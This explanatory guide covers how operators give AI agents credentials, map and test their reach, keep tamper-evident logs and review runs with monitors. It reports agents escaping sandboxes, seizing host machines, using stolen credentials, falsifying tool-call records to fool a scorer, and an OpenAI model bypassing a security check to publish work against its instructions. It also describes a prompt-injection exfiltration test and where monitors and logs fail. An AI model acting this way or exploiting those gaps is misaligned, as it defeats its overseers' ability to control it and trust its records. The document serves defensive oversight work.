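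Many agents carry an API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request. The key doesn't prove who is asking, because the service accepts it from anyone who has a copy. In April 2026, according to rud.is, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was reachable for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of the exposure came before the company knew.

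Short-lived tokens limit this kind of exposure. A token is a credential that a central service, the issuer, creates for a stated purpose and period. If a thief copies a one-hour token at a random moment, the token stays valid for another half hour on average. But the thief may be able to steal the next one through the same flaw, as the contractors perhaps could have.

Issuing a separate token for each run also makes the logs more precise. In the imagined fleet, a credential shared by all of an agent's runs lets the operator trace a log entry only to the ten runs that agent completed that day, whereas a token for each run identifies the exact one. The operator then needs at least 10,000 tokens a day, and more if some runs are long, since a ten-hour run needs ten one-hour tokens or forty 15-minute ones. At each renewal, the operator can check that the run is still in the register and that nobody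 has ordered it to stop. But refusing a renewal takes effect only when the current token expires, so the operator needs a faster method for emergencies.

Engineers already have much of the technology for giving agents identities. NIST names the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), which lets infrastructure check where and how a program runs and then issue it an identity, so nobody has to leave a permanent key on the machine. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which a program signs each request using a secret that it never sends, so a copied token is useless without that secret. Neither method helps much if an agent takes control of the machine that holds the secret. The system that issues identities needs even stronger protection, because an agent that controlled it could create a valid identity for any run.

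### Tying a sub-agent to the person who started the task

Suppose an engineer, Maria, asks agent A to renew the certificates on five servers. The issuer gives A a token that names Maria as the person who started the task. A then starts sub-agent B to deal with server 3. Instead of handing B its own token, A asks the issuer for a new one:

| Holder | Started by | Delegated by | Permission | Valid for |
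|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Maria | – | Replace certificates on servers 1 to 5 | 60 minutes |
| Sub-agent B | Maria | A | Replace the certificate on server 3 | 15 minutes |

The issuer compares the request with A's token and refuses anything that A could not do itself. Permissions can therefore shrink but not grow as the task passes down the chain. When B replaces the certificate, server 3 logs all three names. If A had passed on its own token, the log would have named A, and B could have changed all five servers.

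NIST points to a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry this information through chains of people and agents and to narrow permissions at each step. Another specification, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request permission for a narrowly described action instead of a broad category such as "manage servers".

The chain breaks when agents delegate through ordinary messages. If A messages an existing agent, C, and asks it to change server 3, C will use its own token, which names whoever started C. The log won't mention Maria or A. Agents in the July breach coordinated mostly through messages and files on a shared service, so tokens of this kind would have identified each agent's run but not the message that prompted it. When Maria's name does appear in a log, the investigator knows whom to ask, but she may not have wanted the action or known about it.

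Asking Maria to approve each step is unlikely to solve this problem because there would be too many requests. If only 1% of the imagined fleet's 2 million daily tool calls needed approval, people would face 20,000 requests a day. NIST warns of consent fatigue and compares it to a known attack in which intruders send login prompts until the victim accepts one. It mentions approving a plan for the task in advance as one possible remedy.

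Identity is harder to establish once an agent deals with outsiders. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes making information about an AI instance available to anyone who interacts with it, and finds the strongest case for this where agents make financial transactions or contact real people. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that an identifier can cover an agent's use of outside tools and services, whereas a watermark covers only the text, images or sound it produces. The paper also considers how such measures would affect privacy and the concentration of power, which matter more for a public system than for an operator's internal one. An identifier would have shortened the search for the source of the Hugging Face breach if the agents' traffic had carried it. Agents that use other people's leaked credentials have little reason to attach an identifier, so the operator would have to add it at a gateway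 that the agents can't bypass.

There is no finished standard for any of this. The two papers are proposals from 2024. NIST (2026) published the draft by Booth and colleagues in February and took comments until 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, and NIST continues to take feedback on a rolling basis. It still describes the project as a potential one whose scope it has yet to settle. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses where the original draft had "AI".)

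### Drawing the reach graph

A good credential identifies the agent and lists what it may do directly. To find out what the agent can affect indirectly, the operator can draw a graph in which an arrow from one system to another means that the first can change what happens on the second. In this example, the operator has allowed an agent to use three services:

| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
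|---|---|---|
| Agent | Issue tracker | Direct permission |
| Agent | Document store | Direct permission |
| Agent | Package service | Direct permission to download and upload |
| Package service | Internet | Fetches packages it doesn't already hold |
| Package service | Build machine | Build machine installs its packages |
| Build machine | 50 web servers | Copies finished software to them |

Write R₀ for the set that contains only the agent. Tracing the agent's reach link by link then means repeating one step:

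Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {every system to which an arrow leads from a member of Rₖ}

The first round adds the three services, the second adds the internet and the build machine, and the third adds the 50 web servers. The fourth adds nothing, so the procedure stops. The list of direct permissions has three entries, but the agent can reach 54 of the operator's systems and the public internet.

The arrow to the build machine is easy to miss. The build machine opens the connection to the package service, so the firewall's rules list the connection in that direction. But whoever uploaded a package can influence the machine that installs it. An operator that copies its graph from the firewall's rules will therefore leave out this arrow and the 50 web servers it leads to.

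Making the agent's access read-only removes its route to the build machine but not its route to the internet, because the package service fetches a package from the internet when someone asks to read one it doesn't hold.

The graph should also include stored credentials. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that agents may find forgotten ones and use them to gain more access. If the document store in the example contains an administrator's password, the graph should have an arrow from the store to everything the password gives access to.

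A graph can also overstate reach. The build machine might install only packages signed by a trusted person, in which case the agent's uploads would have no effect. If the operator draws an arrow for every conceivable influence, nearly everything in a large network is connected to everything else, and the graph no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. The graph is more useful if the operator labels each arrow with the check that guards it and then tests that check.

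Changes to shared services usually do the most good. Limiting the package service to an approved list of packages narrows the route to the internet for every agent that uses it, while removing one agent's access affects only that agent. Anthropic made several broad changes like this in 2026. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, retired shared internal services, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.

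### Testing what the agent can reach

Operators usually use configuration files to graph what agents can reach, but these files describe the intended setup. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, Claude models had internet access because an outside evaluator's environment was misconfigured, although they were instructed that they had none. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration.

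In a basic test, the tester works inside the agent's sandbox with the agent's own credential and tries to reach destinations that the sandbox should block. One of these is an outside server that the operator has set up for the test, and the tester checks its log to see what arrived. An error message inside the sandbox is weaker evidence that a request was blocked, because a service in between may have delivered the request before the error occurred. To test the connection from the package service to the build machine, the tester can upload a harmless labelled package and look for it on the build machine and the web servers.

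Tests like these cover only the routes the tester has thought of. Anthropic therefore asks outside evaluators to have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox before they evaluate it with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. The model examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. It does this under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Before every evaluation, evaluators must also confirm that the sandbox is sealed.

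Anthropic advises running these escape tests at length, since an evaluation may involve hundreds or thousands of runs. Suppose an agent finds an unintended route in one run out of 1,000. A test of 100 runs would miss the route about 90% of the time, and the operator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The imagined fleet, with its 10,000 runs a day, would find it about ten times a day. These figures assume that runs are independent, so agents that can share what they find would use the route far more often.

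When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Such errors can return with any change to the network, so an operator should repeat its tests after each change and, between tests, compare the connections its network equipment records with the graph. A connection that the graph doesn't predict means either that an arrow is missing or that somebody has changed the configuration.

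## Recording actions and keeping the records trustworthy

To compare real connections with a reach graph, an operator needs records of those connections and of the agents' actions that explain them. A log is a series of entries, each describing one event. Most of its value depends on decisions the operator makes before anything goes wrong.

### What an entry should contain

Suppose the certificate agent runs a command that installs a new certificate. A useful entry for that tool call has at least these fields:

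| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and run | Certificate agent, run 4821 | Finding the owner and the transcript |
| Parent task | "Renew five certificates", started by Maria | Connecting a sub-agent's action to the original request |
| Time | 02:14:12.040 UTC | Putting events on different machines in order |
| Tool | Shell | Separating commands from file writes and web requests |
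| Arguments | The exact command | Learning what the agent asked for |
| Result | Success or failure, and the output | Learning what the model read before its next step |
| Credential | Identifier of the run's token | Matching the entry to other services' logs |
| Model and prompt version | Exact model, version 12 of its instructions | Finding other runs with the same fault |

The credential field should hold an identifier and never the secret itself, or anyone who can read the log can use the credential.

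Old instructions that nobody had revisited led to the job deletions at Anthropic. If every log entry includes the prompt version, one search finds all the other runs that used the same instructions. The version is easy to leave out because instructions feel like part of the setup.

Recording the time of each action as it happens is easier than recovering it later. The July transcripts were missing timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not reconstruct the timestamps within the time and computing power available.

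The agent's software should write one log entry before it executes a call and another when the result comes back. If the machine crashes in between, the log contains a request without a result, so an investigator knows where to look. Numbering the calls in each run also helps, because a log that jumps from call 41 to call 43 is missing the entries for call 42.

Some events besides tool calls are worth recording. When a run grows too long for the model to process in full, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary (compaction). An instruction such as "don't touch server 4" can disappear from the summary, and the list of tool calls won't show why the agent later touched server 4. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes writing an entry whenever software moves or rewrites the information an agent works from, including when it compacts text, consolidates stored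 memories or rolls a run back to an earlier state. Its tests used faults that the researchers had planted. Checking whether an instruction survived compaction takes an extra model call, and nobody has yet measured how much overhead this adds or how many real failures it catches.

A numerical controller needs a much smaller log. If cooling controllers at 20 sites each change their targets every five minutes, they produce 5,760 entries a day. Each entry should include the sensor readings the controller used, the target it requested, its forecast, and whether the local equipment accepted the target.

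### Following one task across several services

The certificate agent's work leaves entries in at least three places: the agent's own software, the service that issues certificates, and the web server. A trace links them. The software that starts the task creates a long random number, the trace identifier, and sends it along with every request. Each service copies the identifier into its own log. Each step also gets an identifier of its own and records the step that caused it:

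| Time | Service | Step | Caused by | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05.120 | Agent software | A | – | Run 4821 starts |
| 02:14:09.310 | Agent software | B | A | Agent requests a certificate for server 3 |
| 02:14:09.350 | Certificate service | C | B | Service issues the certificate |
| 02:14:12.040 | Agent software | D | A | Agent requests installation |
| 02:14:12.090 | Web server | E | D | Server replaces the file and restarts |

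All five entries carry the same trace identifier, so one search retrieves every entry for the task. The "caused by" column shows which entry led to which, even if the web server's clock is a few seconds slow.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software records, has conventions for generative AI. They name the main operations, such as `invoke_agent` for starting an agent, `chat` for a request to a model and `execute_tool` for a tool call. They also name the fields, such as `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.tool.name`. Shared names let an operator use the same search on logs from agents built by different companies. OpenTelemetry has renamed fields between versions of these conventions, so the operator should record which version each program follows.

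The conventions treat the content of messages, tool arguments and results as optional because it may be sensitive. An operator that installs the software with its default settings may therefore learn that an agent ran a shell command but not which command. The conventions also describe what software did but not who authorised it, so the operator has to add its own fields for the credential and for the person who started the task.

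Any program can copy or make up a trace identifier, so a service should record the caller's credential next to it. The trace also ends at any software that doesn't pass the identifier on, and a script the agent has just written almost certainly won't.

### Where to record

An operator can record an agent's activity at four points:

| Recording point | What it covers well | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
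|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | Requests, results, reasoning, model version | Whatever a script does after it starts | An agent that controls this software |
| The host's operating system | Programs, files and connections on that machine | The reason for them, and events on other machines | Anyone with full control of the machine |
| The network boundary | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Encrypted content, and activity that stays inside | Anyone who controls the network equipment |
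| The cloud control plane | New machines, changed permissions, use of secrets | Activity inside each machine | The cloud provider, or an administrator who can switch logging off |

The control plane is the part of a cloud service that creates machines and grants permissions. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, and this may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Anyone reading the agents' transcripts would see the requests, but the change itself took place in the control plane.

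Records from the agent's software are the most detailed but usually the least independent, since that software often runs beside the agent. Network records are less detailed, but an agent would have to take over separate equipment to change them. An operator who can afford only two recording points should probably choose these two, because their weaknesses overlap least. OpenAI is now adding a common baseline of identity, network and control-plane monitoring across its research environments, and more sensors on individual machines.

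### Comparing requests with observed actions

With two recording points, the operator can check one against the other. Suppose the agent's log contains the request "run renew.sh", and the operating system's log for the next few seconds contains four events:

1. The script started.
2. It read the web server's settings.
3. It connected to the certificate service.
4. It connected to an address that appears nowhere in the task.

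The first three fit the request. The fourth might be an update check that the script's author added years ago, or a data leak. Someone reading only the agent's log would have had no reason to ask which it was.

The agent's log may also contain a command that the operating system never recorded. Either the command failed before it started, the sensor had stopped, or the agent's log is false. All three need attention, though only the last suggests that somebody tampered with the log.

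The hard part is deciding which events belong to which request. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a system that does this on Linux using eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the operating system's core, or kernel. AgentSight collects two streams. One is the agent's traffic with its model, which AgentSight reads on the agent's machine at the points where the traffic is unencrypted. The other consists of kernel events, such as programs starting, files opening and connections forming. It then links an event to a model's response using three clues:

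- **Descent.** The agent's process, or one of the processes it started, caused the event.
- **Timing.** The event followed the response within 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text.** A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.

A second language model reads the combined record and looks for actions that don't fit the task. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and the second model rated the sequence as a likely attack. The researchers staged this single attack, so the test shows that the method can work but doesn't measure its recall or false-positive rate.

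An agent could evade AgentSight's tracking without meaning to. Suppose the certificate agent schedules a renewal script for 3 a.m. and then finishes. At 3 a.m., the machine's scheduler starts the script. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, and several hours have passed, so AgentSight can't use descent or timing to connect the script to the agent.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each exchange with the model so that later actions can be traced to it. The kernel passes the label to any program the agent starts and any file it writes. If the file is a script that a scheduler runs later, the scheduler picks up the label when it opens the file, and the script's actions carry the label too. In the researchers' two tests, one with a delayed script and one in which a file written by an agent influenced a later session, AgentLoupe traced the action to the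 exchange that caused it.

If every program that reads a labelled file gets the label, and every file it then writes does too, much of the machine may soon carry that label. AgentLoupe limits this spread by starting a new label with each independent request to the model and keeping only a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues claim complete coverage in their introduction, but their tests better support the caution at the end of the paper, where they acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

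*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also tracks influence through files but leaves out the model's traffic. It therefore can't identify the request behind an action, but it never has to read anyone's prompts. In a controlled test, it reconstructed a chain of events across several processes that was missing from the agent software's own trace. It tracks only successful operations on programs and ordinary files, which keeps false links out of its graph. The operator still needs another record for refused attempts, which can be the earliest warning, like the three that OpenAI's rebuilt package service blocked on 6 July.

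All three systems slow the agent's work a little:

| System | Tasks in the test | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | Studying a code repository, writing code, compiling | 3.4%, 4.9%, 0.4% |
| AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | The same three kinds of task | 4.5%, 2.5%, 1.7% |
| AgentLoupe, measured by Bao and colleagues | The same three kinds of task | 4.5%, 8.0%, 7.7% |
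| Agent-Warden, measured by Cui and colleagues | Workloads on two types of processor | 0.2% to 3.5% |

Both measurements of AgentSight's overhead average 2.9%, but the figures for single tasks differ by up to a factor of four. Those figures are rough because a model's response time varies from run to run, and Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times and Bao and colleagues five. In Zheng and colleagues' code-writing task, the whole difference was 1.1 seconds in about 23. The results support the conclusion that recording at this level adds a few per cent to running time, and that AgentLoupe's labels add more than AgentSight's matching. None of the tests resembles a site with dozens of busy agents.

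These systems also depend on nobody hostile controlling the kernel, an assumption Cui and colleagues state openly. In the July incident, agents broke that assumption. On 9 July two of them gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, and ten days later others took over an underlying physical or cloud machine in the cluster. Once an agent controls the host, the host's log is no more independent than the agent's own, and the operator has to rely on records from outside the machine.

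Matching at fleet scale also leaves many events unexplained. If the imagined fleet generates 200 million host events a day and software explains 99.9% of them, 200,000 remain. So an operator should start with the kinds of events that are both rare and serious, such as a connection to a new destination or a program gaining administrator rights.

### How much to store

For the imagined fleet, with 2 million tool calls a day, suppose that an average call takes up 5 kilobytes (kB) and that each call causes about 100 host events of 300 bytes each:

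2,000,000 calls × 5 kB = 10 GB a day

200,000,000 host events × 300 bytes = 60 GB a day

The total is 70 GB a day, or 12.6 terabytes (TB) over 180 days. One large hard disk could hold a single copy, so limited storage is not a good reason to leave agents unrecorded.

The estimate is sensitive to the length of runs. A run of 200 calls at 5 kB each takes up 1 MB, but many transcripts from the July incident were far longer. A transcript of 5 million tokens, at roughly four bytes a token, takes up 20 MB, and 10,000 of those a day would come to 200 GB. That is nearly three times the whole estimate above, but an organisation that can pay for the models could easily afford to store it.

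Searching and protecting the data takes more effort than storing it, so operators will want to keep less. They can sample, which means recording only a share of events, but a poor choice of what to sample destroys the links between events. Suppose a leak involves three events in the same trace, and the operator keeps a random 10% of all events. The chance that all three survive is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the operator instead keeps every event from a random 10% of traces, the chance rises to one in ten, which still means losing nine such leaks out of ten.

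Some events are therefore unsuitable for sampling at all:

- every tool call, with its arguments
- every use of a credential, and every change to permissions
- every program start, and every connection that leaves the sandbox
- every refusal, approval and override by a person
- every start of a sub-agent
- every change to the logging itself, and every flag from a monitor

Repeated reads of the same library files, routine health checks and measurements of processor load make up a large part of most host logs. Operators can drop many of these entries with little loss.

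The operator can also thin the log later. Suppose it keeps all tool calls for 180 days, all host events for 14 days, and a tenth of the host events after that. It then stores 1.8 TB of calls, 0.84 TB of recent host events and about 1 TB of older ones, or 3.6 TB instead of 12.6 TB. Fourteen days would have been too short for OpenAI, because an agent first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April, three months before the alert that led OpenAI to its agents. If the operator exempts the events listed above from thinning, it keeps such a file write only when the write also appears as a tool call or a connection.

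### The privacy cost of complete records

A complete log also contains a copy of all the data the agents handled. If an agent reads a customer's record, the record is saved in the result field, and if an employee mentions a medical problem when asking to move a deadline, it is saved in the transcript. AgentSight and AgentLoupe capture the unencrypted text of all this traffic by design. An intruder who gains access to the log may therefore find more in it than in any single system it covers.

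An operator can reduce the harm without losing the evidence. It can store the content of calls separately from the other fields, so that an analyst who only needs to know which agent contacted which service never opens a customer's file. It can require a second person's approval to read content and log each time someone does. It can also replace passwords and account numbers with a keyed fingerprint, a short code computed from the value and a secret key. The same password always produces the same fingerprint, so an investigator can still see that two runs used it, but nobody without the key can check guesses at the password against the fingerprint. Matching credentials connected OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's, so deleting such values outright would make such connections harder to find.

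The conflict between detecting misuse and protecting customers' secrecy can't be removed entirely, because some misuse becomes visible only over time. rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers for whom it had previously agreed to keep none. Anthropic argues that a single request in a hacking campaign can look harmless, and says it has caught several attacks through compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests. This is a sound argument that keeping data helps detection, but it doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the loss to customers with good reasons for secrecy, such as hospitals and law firms. The law also sets minimum and maximum retention periods for some records.

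### Making later changes visible

Tamper-evident logging makes it possible to detect when an intruder, or an agent with too much access, has edited an old log entry. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short, fixed-length code. A common hash function, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte code. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code.

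**A hash chain** links each entry to the ones before it. Write e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on for the entries, H for the hash function, and ‖ for joining two pieces of text end to end. Starting from an agreed value h₀, the logging software computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ H(eₙ))

Each new code is calculated from the latest entry and the previous code, so it depends on every earlier entry too. If somebody edits e₂, then h₂ changes, and so does every later code. The operator needs to keep only the last code somewhere safe. To check the log, it recalculates the codes and compares the last one with the saved copy.

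This works well for checking a whole log but badly for checking one entry. To confirm an entry from the middle of a day's 2 million tool calls, an auditor needs the hashes of the roughly 1 million entries after it, which total about 32 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

**A Merkle tree** makes the proof much shorter. Take eight entries. The software hashes each one, joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four codes. It does the same again to get two, and once more to get one, called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log's keeper supplies three hashes:

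1. the hash of entry 4
2. the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
3. the combined hash of entries 5 to 8

The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, then with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and finally with the hash for entries 5 to 8. If the final result matches the root the auditor already holds, entry 3 is genuine. An edited entry would give a different result.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. Two million lies between 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million) and 2²¹ (about 2.10 million), so a proof for one of the fleet's two million daily tool calls needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. A single tree for all 360 million calls over 180 days would need at most 29 hashes per proof, or 928 bytes.

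Crosby and Wallach proposed a tree structure for logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They found that proofs for a log of 80 million events might need 800 megabytes with a hash chain but only 3 kilobytes with their tree. They also required a second kind of proof, which shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's log, unchanged and in the same order. Without it, a dishonest keeper could prove that each entry is in some tree while using a different tree for each auditor.

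Certificate Transparency uses the same structure on the public internet. Its public logs list the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a website's owner can notice a certificate that somebody else obtained in the site's name. Researchers have started to apply these ideas to agents, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* builds its audit records on tamper-evident logging.

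The operator has to send each root to someone the agents can't influence, such as an auditor or another company's storage service. Otherwise, anyone who controls both the log and the only copy of the root can edit an entry, rebuild the tree and store the new root. Entries written since the last root was sent remain exposed. If the imagined fleet's operator sends a root every hour, an intruder could alter up to 83,000 tool calls without causing a proof to fail, or about 1,400 with a root every minute.

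### Entries that were false when written

A valid proof shows that nobody changed an entry after the software committed it to the tree, but not that the entry was true. If an agent gives false information to the software that writes the log, the tree will preserve the false entry unchanged.

In the July incident, Wijk and colleagues found altered tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The true share is probably higher, because they know the AI classifier they used missed some cases. OpenAI, however, says that the logs its graders and monitors see were unaffected.

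Wijk and colleagues' 7% figure covers agents that used the main message board between 7 and 13 July. These were a small minority of the agents in the tests, and there is no reason to think that 7% of the others altered anything. The figure also counts transcripts with any alterations, even small ones. Wijk and colleagues looked for extensive or subtle alterations and found none, but skilful alterations would be the hardest to find. They also had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents had much deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

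OpenAI's statement covers a wider range of runs, since it comes from a review of training as well as evaluations. It is narrower in that it applies only to attempts OpenAI observed, and only to the logs that graders and monitors read. OpenAI doesn't say which logs these are, where its software writes them, or how many attempts it examined.

The statements can both be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues. However, Wijk and colleagues guess that a model checking how an agent had solved its task would have used transcripts like theirs. Both statements could also be true if OpenAI means that nobody edited its logs afterwards, and the altered entries were wrong from the moment the software wrote them. In that case, a Merkle tree check would have passed all 96 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues could not check OpenAI's claim,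 because they did not see its report before publication and had no remit to confirm it. OpenAI reviewed their report before it came out. Until OpenAI says which logs it means, Wijk and colleagues' finding is better documented than OpenAI's claim, and operators should plan for it.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents who wrote about altering transcripts always wanted to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI similarly found little evidence that agents tried to mislead human reviewers. This is mildly reassuring about these models but less so about relying on these logs, since an agent that can falsify a log to improve its score could also falsify it for other reasons.

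### Separate storage and independent sources

Some agents in the July incident realised that they could edit or delete log files on their own machines, but they correctly concluded that those files were not the copy that mattered. An operator wants this to be true of any log files an agent can change.

To keep the records trustworthy, the operator sends log entries to a separate system that accepts new entries but gives the agent no way to change, delete or read old ones. This system should run under a different administrator account, so that a credential that controls the agents' machines doesn't also control the log. Many storage services can lock a file so that no one, including its owner, can delete it before a set date.

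Log entries should go to separate storage as the software writes them, not when the run ends, so that they survive a restart. Restarts left gaps in some of the July transcripts, and others seem to stop early. The operator must also decide what happens when that storage is unavailable. Letting agents continue leaves a gap in the record, which an intruder could cause deliberately, while stopping them turns every logging fault into an outage. A reasonable compromise is to let agents keep reading but prevent them from changing anything.

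Separate storage protects a log entry once it arrives. To check whether the entry was true, operators can compare it with independent sources, ideally ones that belong to another organization. If a public certificate authority issues the web server's new certificate, for example, the certificate will normally appear in the Certificate Transparency logs. The operator then has evidence of the renewal that none of its agents can alter. A cloud provider's bill, a supplier's delivery record or an electricity meter can provide similar evidence for other tasks.

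Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about the three incidents the company disclosed in July. The office asked about network logs from the evaluation environments, and whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the evaluation company involved, had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July. These are good questions because Anthropic's search relied on transcripts and initially missed a whole set of them. A network log covers any run that sent traffic through the logging point, even if the search missed its transcript.

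### Test events and the eleven-month gap

A log with no alarming entries may mean that nothing alarming happened, or that recording has stopped. The operator can distinguish the two by causing a harmless event and checking that it appears in the log. If each of the imagined fleet's 20 sites produces one labelled test event an hour at each of the four recording points, the operator should receive 1,920 test entries a day. If any are missing, the operator can tell which site and recording point failed. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, along with decoys that no legitimate program has reason to touch.

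Such tests have to cover filters and logging that have been off from the start, as Anthropic's eleven-month gap shows. One setting switched off both the biological-weapons filters for contractors and the logging of what those filters flagged. According to The Next Web, the filters had not run on this traffic since Anthropic first deployed models with them, in May 2025. An alarm for a sudden drop in flags would not have gone off, because the number had always been zero.

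A test event sent through a contractor's account would have exposed the problem on the first day, but one sent through an ordinary account would have passed because the filters worked there. Operators therefore need to test each route and each exemption. Exemptions deserve the most attention because somebody created them to switch a protection off. It would also help to separate blocking from recording, so that turning off the first can't turn off the second. Research staff may have good reasons to want unblocked answers, but they seldom need recording turned off as well.

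Anthropic could partly repair the gap because it still had the transcripts. It used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent in the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations whose content could have both harmful and harmless uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

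That result depends on the recall of the model that did the first reading because, as far as the published account shows, staff read none of the transcripts it passed over. It also depended on Anthropic keeping transcripts for a long time. If Anthropic had deleted them after 180 days, about five of the eleven months of transcripts would have been gone by the time it discovered the gap. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

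## Reviewing runs with automated monitors and acting on a flag

Even a complete and genuine log can go unread. The imagined fleet produces 10,000 runs a day, so a program has to do the first review of almost every transcript. The operator has to decide what that program looks for, how much of each run it receives, and whether it can stop an agent or only report on it afterwards.

### Rules and models

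The simplest monitor is a fixed rule. For the certificate agent, the rule might raise an alert whenever the agent connects to anything except the certificate service and its own server. Such a rule takes almost no computing power to run and produces the same result every time, whatever the agent writes. But it covers only behaviour that somebody foresaw, and it will raise a false alert when an engineer moves the certificate service to a new address.

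A language model can serve as a monitor instead. The operator gives it the transcript, the task's scope and instructions about what to flag. It can notice that an agent has published customer data through steps that were each allowed, even if nobody wrote a rule for that case. However, it costs more and may give different answers when it reads the same transcript twice. The agent's own text can also mislead the model, just as it can mislead a person.

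Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to run a rule-based or model-based monitor over the tested model's thinking, actions and network activity, and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. Without the scope, a monitor can't distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking a stranger's server. Most operators will probably want both kinds of monitor, with rules for the few things an agent must never do, such as changing its own logging, and a model for everything else.

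### Single actions and whole runs

A monitor that sees one call at a time will miss a leak spread over three harmless-looking calls. Showing it the whole run solves that problem but costs more. If each call adds 5 kB of text, or about 1,250 tokens, the cost for the imagined fleet depends heavily on how often the monitor reads:

| When the monitor reads the run so far | Tokens per run | Tokens per day | Daily cost at $1 per million tokens |
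|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Once, at the end | 250,000 | 2.5 billion | $2,500 |
| Every 20 calls | 1.4 million | 14 billion | $14,000 |
| After every call | 25 million | 251 billion | $251,000 |

The price is invented, and an operator can reduce the cost of rereading by storing some of the model's intermediate work. But reading after every call takes about 100 times as many tokens as reading once at the end, because the monitor rereads the earlier calls each time. Reading once is cheap, but the monitor can't flag anything until the agent has finished.

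Long transcripts also make monitors less accurate. *Classifier Context Rot* found that monitors had the most trouble with attacks hidden in the middle of a long transcript, especially when the model answered without reasoning first. In tests reported in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), the company's current monitor caught 87% of the attacks in a hard benchmark, 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came before the attack, and 32% when another 200,000 came after it. An earlier version, which didn't reason before answering, fell from 90% to 5%. The benchmark had only 20 cases, each tested three times, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the earlier version's drop is too large to be chance.

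Checking a run at several points helps because the monitor sees a harmful action while it is still recent. *Classifier Context Rot* found that inserting reminders to look for malicious actions after each tool call can also help. In the imagined fleet, a check every 20 calls would give much of the benefit of checking after every call, at about 5% of the cost.

### OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model

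OpenAI learned from internal use that approving actions one at a time was not enough. In 2026, it gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's usual safeguards blocked forbidden actions and asked the user to approve sensitive ones. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier in their sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

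One test was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published its work. In another task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions and got around a security check that had blocked it.

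Approving steps one at a time couldn't catch harmless-looking steps that added up to a forbidden outcome, and a model that can try for hours has time to learn what the approval system misses. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, so a model could break an early restriction without deliberately evading it. OpenAI paused access and trained the model to remember instructions better.

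It also built a monitor that checks each run in progress for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can resume it if the alarm was false. Users can also inspect the actions in a long session and see when the monitor intervened.

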